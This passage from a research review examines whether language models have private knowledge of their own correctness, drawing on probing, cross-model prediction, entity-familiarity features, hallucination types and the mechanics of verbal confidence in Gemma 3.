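Both scores fell, but the encoder's fell further, so the activations' lead grew. On Explain, a set with longer answers, the lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 when the subject areas were new. So much of the original performance came from patterns in the questions, although the activations also contained information the encoder didn't capture. The lead is only a rough estimate of self-knowledge, because a small encoder can't recognise everything that makes a question hard, such as how obscure a named person is.

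How much a probe outperforms prompt-based baselines also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes in four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with the best of four baselines built from features of the prompt. On a new set of 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best baseline at predicting correctness by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the lead was 21 to 25 points on balanced samples of PopQA and TriviaQA, between two and six times Qwen's lead on the same sets.

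One possible reason is that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. Kazei found no equivalent training in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, but the comparison doesn't test whether this training caused the difference. Even a 25-point lead over word-based features doesn't establish privileged access, since another language model might recognise an obscure name just as well.

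Probes that read a model during or after its answer can also use the answer text as a shortcut. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on the activations in the usual set-up. Comparing two answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty completely. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Across questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as activations did, but the activations still helped to tell right from wrong answers to the same question. This suggests that activations can reflect how a particular attempt is going, which is different from indicating in advance whether the model has the answer.

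### Language models that predict each other's errors

A second large language model is a much stronger outside predictor of a model's correctness than a sentence encoder. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, using about 10,000 past results for each. When the predictors saw only the question, neither model had an advantage in predicting its own correctness. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, while Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

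These two figures are weaker evidence than they look. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always predicted a correct answer would have scored about as well as either model. Two predictors can also have similar accuracy at a single cut-off but differ in how well they rank the questions, and AUROC would detect that difference.

When the predictors were also given the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge (it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right), which lets it check an answer against what it knows more often. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) similarly argues that calibration research often mistakes a model's use of world knowledge for self-assessment.

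Xiao and colleagues have better evidence. They trained a predictor based on Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, and it predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's own results. The general version had about eight times as many training examples, which may explain part of its lead. But it also scored higher on Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own results (0.876 compared with 0.853). In a version that was given only the question, the chosen option and the name of the model that had answered, removing the name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what these predictors learned therefore applied to language models in general.

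### Questions on which two models disagree

If two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, a separate predictor can often forecast which questions one of them will get right without any information about that model. The original P(IK) experiments included a small test that avoids this problem. It used two 12-billion-parameter models pretrained on different text, and only the TriviaQA questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's average P(IK) was about 0.06 higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other model got right, so a small part of the signal was specific to the model.

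Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, developed this idea into a fuller test. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). Each model read the question, and they recorded the activation at its last token in every fifth layer. To predict whether model A would be right, they trained one linear probe on A's activations and another on B's:

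$$\hat y_A = f\bigl(h_A(q)\bigr) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat y_A = g\bigl(h_B(q)\bigr).$$

Both probes have the same target, which is A's correctness. If A's activations contain private information about A, the first probe should do better.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations generally did not predict its correctness better than other models' activations did. Only Gemma's had a significant advantage, of about 0.02 in AUROC on the factual questions. Gemma's activations were also unusually good at predicting the other models' correctness, so they may simply contain more information about the questions.

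Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a private signal. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. If model B's activations perfectly revealed whether B would succeed, but contained nothing specific to model A, a probe using them would still correctly predict whether A would succeed 80% of the time when the models agreed on 80% of questions.

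They therefore tested the probes on disagreement subsets, which contain only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. For TriviaQA, these subsets had 1,588 to 2,320 of the 10,000 questions. The probes learned from the full training data, and only the test questions were restricted to the subsets, because within a subset A is right exactly when B is wrong. A probe trained on a subset could read B's signal about its own correctness, reverse it, and predict A's correctness perfectly.

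On these subsets, each of the three models' own probes predicted that model's performance better than the other models' probes did on all three factual sets, and all nine differences were statistically significant. Seven remained significant when Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-32B as another outside model. The table shows how far each model's own probe led the best outside probe in the analysis with Qwen3-32B, averaged over layers.

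| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

The paper describes the factual advantage as about 5%. That matches the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that a model's own probe covers:

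$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}.$$

For the three smaller models, these shares and the differences in the table give AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 for probes on the models' own activations on the factual disagreement subsets, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on the full sets. The probes lost most of their ability to predict errors on questions where the models disagreed.

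Some of this drop is expected even if the private signal is strong. Models tend to disagree on borderline questions, where a small change could make a right answer wrong, and such outcomes are hard to predict from any signal.

The comparison also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. During training, it learns to use B's signal about B, which usually helps, but on the disagreement subset that signal favors the wrong prediction. In two of the nine cases, the model's own probe was close to chance and led only because the outside probe was slightly below chance. An outside probe can be misled this way only if B's activations contain information specific to B, so the result is still evidence that some models have private information, though it is less clear which model in each pair has it.

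### Where the advantage appears

In the factual sets, a model's own activations had no advantage in the early layers. An advantage became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the network and grew with depth, reaching 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layers of the three smaller models. Ashuach and colleagues think it emerges as the model retrieves stored facts, which differ from model to model. Their evidence is correlational, and they suggest steering along the probe's direction as a next step.

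Much of the signal on the full sets came from the names and nouns in the questions. When the researchers gave a model only these words from each question, probes kept 54% of their above-chance performance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. So a probe may respond largely to whether a name is familiar.

The private advantage did not appear in mathematics at any depth, and on GSM1K the outside probes usually did better. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect. Timing may also matter, since the probe is applied before the model starts working through the problem.

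A signal specific to one model may still not measure what that model knows. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studied cases in which a model confidently misjudged an answer. In four models of up to 14 billion parameters, probes trained to detect correctness often gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model endorsed than to right answers that it rejected. Such a probe follows the model's opinion, which usually agrees with the truth, but it fails on the confident errors that a user would most like to catch.

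### One difficulty scale for twenty models

Stated confidence shows even less sign of private knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much stronger than the models in the probing experiments. Before attempting each question, a model predicted, yes or no, whether it could answer. The six benchmarks covered facts, law, mathematics and scientific code. For SQuAD, Moran and Whiting removed the passages that contain the answers, so the models had to rely on memory.

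To picture their method, suppose all the models rank the questions in the same order, from easy to hard, and each answers yes up to its own cut-off. A model with a higher cut-off then answers yes to every question that a model with a lower cut-off does, plus some harder ones. If each model judged its own knowledge instead, each would answer yes to some questions where the other answered no.

To measure this, Moran and Whiting assumed that each yes or no showed whether a hidden, continuous level of confidence had passed the model's cut-off. They estimated how strongly these hidden levels were correlated between models, then used factor analysis to find how many separate scales were needed to explain the correlations. On SQuAD, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. One scale also dominated on MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, though less strongly. The mathematics and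 code results violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat them as exploratory.

Models that share a scale could still have some self-knowledge, so the researchers compared them in pairs. If Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't, Claude should be more likely to get it right. For each pair, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance across all the questions. This correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on the competition problems of Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH.

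Even these small correlations need not reflect self-knowledge. Pairing a strong model that usually answers yes with a weak one that usually answers no will produce a positive correlation, even if neither model distinguishes between questions. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. On MATH, models trained to reason had often solved the problem while predicting whether they could. The correlation was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model, where the median was 0.129, and was not significant in pairs of the same type.

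The shared confidence scale was an imperfect guide to difficulty. On SQuAD, a question's position on this scale had a correlation of 0.59 with its position on a similar scale built from the models' results. The correlation fell to 0.23 on questions where the models differed in both confidence and performance. Part of the drop occurred because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range, which lowers almost any correlation.

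The other models' opinions were also a good substitute for a model's own. Moran and Whiting asked Claude 3 Haiku the confidence question 20 times for each SQuAD question, and the share of yes answers predicted Haiku's correctness with an AUROC of 0.622. The average of single answers from all the models scored 0.750. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.731 and 0.751. But averaging over many models reduces random error, so this result doesn't prove that a model's own answers carry no information that the other models' answers lack.

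### Whether the two results conflict

Ashuach and colleagues found private information about factual recall, and Moran and Whiting found none. The results are compatible because Ashuach and colleagues examined activations, while Moran and Whiting examined the models' answers. A probe can learn a faint pattern from thousands of labelled examples, while a model that answers yes or no has to compress everything into one word. The private signal in the activations was also small, so a yes-or-no answer could reveal little of it. In both experiments, most of the predictable variation in correctness was common to many models, and neither group found private knowledge of success in mathematics beyond what a model learns by attempting the problem.

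Other evidence suggests that a model's answers can leave out information it has. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier to predict whether GPT-4o's answers on MMLU-Pro were correct, using features of the question and of the text the model wrote while judging its confidence. The classifier's AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.632 for the model's repeated yes-or-no answers. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where a model's probabilities directly measure what it has learned. They tested for introspection by checking whether a model's answers to questions about language predicted its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, and their results count against it.

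A private signal in the activations also needn't come from self-monitoring. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) considers the related finding that a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can. It attributes this to the model's access to its own learned concepts, which doesn't require awareness of its own processing. A probe might likewise detect only a by-product of retrieval.

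The best evidence that stronger models use some confidence signal comes from their choices about when to answer. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, let models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Many were more likely to answer questions they had got right in an earlier test, even after Ackerman adjusted for topic, length and other signs of difficulty. The effect was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3. For models whose output probabilities were available, the correlation between uncertainty in the earlier test and passing reached nearly 0.5. Ackerman did not compare these choices with other models' errors, so they may partly reflect difficulty shared across models that the adjustments missed.

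## Recognising a name versus knowing the fact

A model may have been trained on a lot of text about a person and still lack the fact needed to answer a question about them. This matters for probes like Ashuach and colleagues', which may respond largely to how familiar a name is. Familiarity is a reasonable guide to what a model knows about obscure names, since a model that has hardly seen a name has rarely learned anything about it, but it is a worse guide for famous ones.

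### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for a signal of whether a model can recall facts about a name. They used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations into features, which often correspond to something a person can describe, such as a topic or a tone.

Their names came from four groups: basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature they calculated

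$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where each *f* is the share of those names on which the feature is active. They then looked for features that separated known from unknown names in all four groups, and found the best ones in the middle layers. One feature in the 2-billion-parameter model responds to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B have similar features.

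When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost every question about unknown names and also declined to give LeBron James's birthplace. The unmodified model declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but strengthening the known-name feature made it invent one, 1 August 1994. Across all the questions, though, strengthening that feature reduced refusals only slightly.

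The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before any chat training, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training connected refusal to a recognition mechanism that already existed. They also found a possible link between recognition and recall. Some attention heads move facts about a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names, but strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names.

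Ferrando and colleagues had to search again for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using only questions the model had tried to answer. The best feature they found in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.73. It also responds to ordinary text about things nobody has disclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

### A refusal pathway that familiar names suppress

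Researchers at Anthropic traced how features of this kind interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when the model replies to a user. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and replies that it has no record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball", because features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

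This pathway can produce a made-up answer when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active, but more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined without intervention. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have switched off the default refusal even though the model had no correct answer.

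The account is based on a handful of prompts, and it is incomplete. Strengthening the unknown-name features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Most of the interventions also required feature values well beyond those in the original prompts, so the model may rely on these features less than the results suggest.

### Natural values and forced values

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this concern on Ferrando and colleagues' two features in Gemma 2 2B. Strong steering again made the model decline more questions about unknown names, 79% compared with 33% without steering. They then set the unknown-name feature to a value near the top of its natural range at the last token of the name. The share of declined questions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the noise. When they instead set the feature at that token to the much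 higher value that steering produces, the share rose by 12 points.

They also paired questions about known and unknown names, and copied the feature's value from each unknown name into its known partner. If the feature carried the difference between the two, the model should have started declining the questions about known names. The measure is

$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{copied}} - A_{\text{known}}}{A_{\text{unknown}} - A_{\text{known}}},$$

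where *A* is the share of questions the model declines. A value of 1 would mean that the feature accounts for the whole difference. The unknown-name feature scored 0.12 and the known-name feature 0.05, and neither result differed significantly from zero.

An experiment with aliases gave a similar result for recall. Gemma answers questions more accurately when they use the usual name of something, such as the game Battlefield Play4Free, than when they use a rare alias, such as BFP4F. The difference was 11.2 points over 500 pairs. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the usual name to the alias recovered 10.6 points of it, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it. So the vector at the name contains what the model needs for recall, but the known-name feature is not the part that improves accuracy.

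Broader directions, computed as the difference between average activations for known and unknown names, had larger effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying natural values along such a direction reproduced 89% of the difference in declined questions, but copying the other way removed only 7% of it. Other components may hold the same information and compensate for the loss. Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern, with 27% reproduced and 61% removed. Familiarity therefore affects refusals at natural strength, but the two published features account for little of that effect.

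A direction that detects unfamiliar names may also fail to control how the model responds to them. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, used questions about invented places such as Norlandia. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe told invented and real names apart perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Yet adding the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of name made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. The perfect separation is also less impressive than it sounds, because the length of the name's input vector, which is available before the first layer, classified 83% of these names correctly.

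The evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering it did not make the model better at choosing when to refuse. Removing 200 features at once made answers about known names worse, with wrong answers rising from 62% to 77% and right ones falling from 8% to zero. Comparing only the size of this effect with that of random removals would have made the intervention look successful.

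Steering was much more effective in Gemma-4-12B. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) added a familiarity direction at a single layer. Steering one way raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way cut refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Some evidence suggests that the model also uses familiarity without steering. The seven famous athletes it refused to describe mostly had the weakest familiarity signals (AUROC 0.955), although seven cases are very few.

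Some of these refusals may only reflect how the reply begins. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's activations along a refusal direction, most of its made-up answers began like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals. In the rest, the model still went on to answer. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations produced the same rate of refusals. The opposite push turned most refusals into made-up answers and left correct answers intact, so this direction controls how the reply starts and not the knowledge behind it.

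### Familiar names, unreliable facts

A model can recognise a name almost perfectly and still get nearly everything about it wrong. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters by asking who or what each name referred to. The names were famous, real but obscure, or invented. A linear probe at the end of the question separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. The probe separated famous from obscure athletes equally well, so it was not just detecting odd-looking names.

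The models' answers about the 42 famous athletes were far less reliable. A strict judge required all five sampled answers to be correct, and a more lenient one ignored harmless omissions and answers that the length limit had cut short.

| Model | Probe AUROC, famous vs invented | Fully correct, strict | Fully correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
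| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smaller models usually identified the athlete and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Probes trained to predict which famous athletes a model would describe correctly gave inconsistent results, and some did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. In 2,520 answers, a third of them about athletes who don't exist, the models refused only twice and hedged only once.

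The familiarity signal depends on the text a model was trained on as well as on the name. In the later study of twelve models, Brzezinka compared the signal for Polish names with how often people had viewed their Wikipedia pages. The rank correlation was 0.57 in the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model but at most 0.11 in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.19 to 0.36 after developers continued training the model on Polish text. In the two models tested, the signal also helped to predict errors after an adjustment for page views and type of name, so it carries at least a little information beyond general difficulty.

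In the opposite mismatch, a model has stored a fact but can't produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares this to having a word on the tip of your tongue. It reports that models can pick the right answer to a reversed question from a list of options even when they can't generate it, and that extra reasoning before answering helps them recall such facts. A signal that a model knows a fact may therefore accurately reflect what it has stored even when the answer it is about to give is wrong.

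### Wrong answers that come from recall

For famous names, the errors that are hardest to detect may come from the same process as correct answers. Barack Obama built a political career in Chicago, so the two names often appear together in training text. That association gives the right answer to a question about where the career began. It gives the wrong answer to a question about Obama's birthplace, which is Honolulu. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use a similar example to introduce their argument that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, and not whether the result is true. (In their version Chicago is the correct answer to where Obama studied, but Obama taught there.)

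The experiment itself used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, which Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 had to complete. To see how much an answer depended on the person named, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the name and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved. If *P* is the original distribution and *Q* the one after blocking, the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

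$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. *D* is zero if blocking the name changes nothing.

Wrong answers with a larger shift than the average for correct answers counted as associated hallucinations, meaning that they came from something the model had learned about the person. Other wrong answers counted as unassociated. For instance, a model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" may just be supplying a plausible city. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral's figures were similar.

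Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals separated correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Correct vs associated errors | Correct vs unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Output probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
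| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral showed the same gap, with the last-token probe reaching an AUROC of 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on other errors. In Llama, agreement between five sampled answers did no better on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.84 on other errors, because the model tends to repeat associated errors across samples.

The last row suggests that the high scores in the right-hand column are weak evidence of self-knowledge. Page views contain no information about the model, yet they detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes. Most of those errors concern obscure people, so a signal of obscurity is enough to find them.

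Training a model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. This was about the same as the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for new questions of that kind to only 33%.

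### How much of the similarity comes from the definition

The attention test that defines the two kinds of error makes some of the results unsurprising. Associated errors by definition depend heavily on the person's name, and many correct answers also depend heavily on it. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this is why blocking attention strongly affects both groups.

The definition also contributes to the gap in detection. Suppose a signal simply equals the shift *D*, with higher values counting as more confident, and let *q* be the share of correct answers with a shift above the average. A correct answer can match or beat an associated error only if its own shift is above the average. A correct answer above the average also beats every unassociated error. Therefore

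$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{associated}} \le q \le \text{AUROC}_{\text{unassociated}}.$$

Any signal closely related to *D* will tend to show the same gap, whatever else is true of the model.

Even the probe's modest 0.69 on associated errors may reflect the size of the shift rather than a signal of truth. Every associated error has an above-average shift, while many correct answers don't, so a trained probe could use a large shift as a sign of error. If half the correct answers have above-average shifts, and those shifts are distributed like the associated errors' shifts, then treating a higher *D* as a sign of error would give an AUROC of 0.75.

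But the definition doesn't guarantee that detection fails. Among the answers that depend heavily on the name, a signal that tracks truth could still separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but none of the signals tested did this well.

Cheang and colleagues ran several further checks that vary in how independent they are. Corrupting the internal representation of the name changed correct answers and associated errors much more than unassociated errors. This adds little, because information at the name can reach the end of the prompt only through attention, which the original test had already blocked. Comparing the vectors at the last token has a similar problem. By layer 25, the vectors for different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, as did the vectors for associated errors, while the vectors for unassociated errors stayed closer together at about 0.5. Cheang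 and colleagues attribute this difference to how much information arrives from the name, which is close to what the categories measure.

The length of the vectors at the name is better evidence, because measuring it involves no intervention and the model computes those vectors before it moves the information on. The vectors were nearly equal in length for correct answers and associated errors, and up to about 5% shorter for unassociated errors. Popularity is the most independent check, because it is measured outside the model. In the least-viewed third of the popularity scale, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most-viewed third, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors thus occur mainly where correct recall does, as the hypothesis predicts. But even in the most-viewed third, about 70% of the errors were unassociated.

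The two groups of errors can also be described more simply, by how confident the model was. Llama's probabilities were concentrated on a few tokens for correct answers and associated errors, and spread widely for unassociated errors. Blocking the name probably shifts a concentrated distribution more than a spread-out one, so the test may largely have picked out confident errors. Output probability would then almost inevitably fail to separate them from correct answers. This fits Lu's finding that correctness probes often score a wrong answer highly when the model endorses it.

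The results support the claim that these signals mostly reflect recall, but they don't show that the models have no internal signal of truth. The probes that failed may have missed information in a more complex form, and they read the model before it had written its answer. Both models are also small by current standards and had no chat training, and all the questions were about family members and birth dates.

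### What a calibrated average hides

Cheang and colleagues' figures for Llama can illustrate how such a signal would look in a standard evaluation. At the percentages given above, the model would get 520 of 1,000 questions right about people from the most popular group, and 50 of 1,000 about people from the least popular. One hypothetical signal depends only on whether a name is famous, and gives a confidence of 0.52 for the first group and 0.05 for the second. Another detects perfectly whether an answer comes from recall, but not whether it is true. It gives 0.79 to the 720 recalled answers, of which 570 are right, and 0 to the rest.

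| Signal | ECE | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, famous people | Errors it can't tell from right answers, famous people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the name | 0 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 480 of 480 |
| Detects recall | 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 140 of 480 |

Both signals are perfectly calibrated. The first gives every answer about a famous person the same confidence, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones in that group. Its overall AUROC of 0.79 comes entirely from the difference between famous and obscure people. The second signal is much better, but it gives 150 wrong answers the same confidence as the right ones, and 140 of those are about famous people. The overall AUROC hides this almost as much as the ECE does. Reporting scores separately for famous and obscure people would be enough to reveal the first signal's flaw. Revealing the second's also requires separating the errors by how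 the model produced them, as Cheang and colleagues recommend.

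## How a model computes the confidence it states

A model that writes "90%" has to produce that number itself, whereas a probe reads the model's activations from outside. Zhao and colleagues found a circuit that raises such numbers largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model computes its confidence and from what information. Most of its experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, and TriviaQA questions.

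### Two accounts of timing and two of content

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, from the earlier question and answer. Or it might assess every answer as it finishes writing, store the result in the residual stream, and retrieve it if asked. Kumaran and colleagues call the first account "just-in-time" computation and the second "cached retrieval".

When a model computes its confidence is a separate question from what that confidence consists of. Neuroscientists who study decisions distinguish first-order from second-order accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, the same signal selects the answer and sets the confidence in it; in a language model, that signal would be the output probability. In a second-order account, a separate evaluation of the chosen answer sets the confidence.

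The difference matters for noticing mistakes. If a model picks the more probable of two answers, a first-order confidence in its choice can't fall below 50%, so the model can never conclude that it probably chose wrongly. A second-order evaluation can disagree with the choice. (The contrast is less sharp for open questions, where the most probable answer may have a probability of only 20%.)

To test when Gemma computes its confidence, Kumaran and colleagues had it answer each question and then showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt. The answer was followed by a line break, instructions listing ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon, after which Gemma wrote its label. A transformer's computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so the computation at the line break can't depend on the request for a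 rating. If Gemma later uses confidence information from the line break, it must have computed that information before processing the request.

However, the prompt first tells the model that it will see an answer it gave before, which may lead it to assess that answer. The experiments therefore test whether the model evaluates an answer before reading the request, which is slightly different from testing whether it does so whenever it answers a question.

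### From the line break to the colon

For the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 answers that Gemma had labelled "Almost certain" and 25 that it had labelled "No chance". They subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first to get a direction. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's confidence ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effects peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at an earlier colon in the instructions.

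This order fits a model that stores its confidence at the line break and retrieves it at the colon. Unlike steering, patching tests activations that the model produces itself. In 200 high-confidence cases, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. This removed the answer from the model's input, and its ratings fell to the lowest label. They then restored one original activation at a time. Restoring the line break's activation at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's recovered none. Restoring the colon's activation in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the model computes the label directly from that vector.

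Mean ablation tested whether the model needs the same activations to produce its confidence ratings. Replacing the activation at the line break with an average over high- and low-confidence cases partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. At the colon, the disruption began after layer 30. Ablating the token after the line break had no effect on the ratings.

These results don't show whether the line break holds an assessment of the answer or just a copy of it. To find out, Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break activations between questions. They tested 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence cases, giving each an activation from a high-confidence donor and, in a separate run, one from a low-confidence donor. Donors were matched on question and answer length. They reasoned that if the activation held only a copy of the answer, both kinds of donor should cause similar disruption.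 Instead, high-confidence donors raised low ratings and low-confidence donors lowered high ones, by more than swaps between cases of similar confidence did. The effect peaked at layer 26.

The swap result could also occur if the line break holds a summary of the donor's question and answer, which later layers then rate. The steering result is evidence against this, since averaging over 25 cases cancels most of what is specific to each. Neither experiment shows that the stored information is about the model's own knowledge. A signal that a question is obscure would also transfer from one case to another, and the donors were not matched on difficulty.

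### Blocking the routes between tokens

Kumaran and colleagues traced the route by attention blocking, which stops information from passing directly from one token to another. They used the ten-label prompt and a much shorter one that had the model answer with a number from 0 to 9. As a control for both prompts, they blocked attention from the colon to the token after the line break, which changed about 10% of ratings.

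| Prompt | Tokens blocked | What they could not read | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten labels | Colon | Question and answer | about 10% |
| Ten labels | All later tokens | Line break | 20% |
| Ten labels | All later tokens | Last token of the answer | 50% |
| Ten labels | All later tokens except the line break | Last token of the answer | 20% |
| Ten labels | All later tokens | Whole answer | 70% |
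| Ten labels | All later tokens except the line break | Whole answer | 40% |
| 0 to 9 | Colon | Question and answer | about 10% |
| 0 to 9 | Colon | Line break | about 21% |
| 0 to 9 | Line break | Answer | about 20% |

In the short prompt, blocking the line break from attending to the answer had the largest effect at layers 22 to 28, and blocking the colon from attending to the line break had the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. So information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. In the ten-label prompt, blocking just the attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the information can travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions between them.

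These results show that the colon doesn't need direct access to the question or the answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the results rule out just-in-time computation, but part of the evaluation could take place at the instruction tokens, which all come after the answer and some of which come after the request. When only the line break had direct access to the answer, 40% of the ratings still changed, four times the control rate. Some information about the answer must therefore normally reach the colon by another route. Kumaran and colleagues also describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway but not the only one, which fits these figures better.

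### Output probability or a separate evaluation

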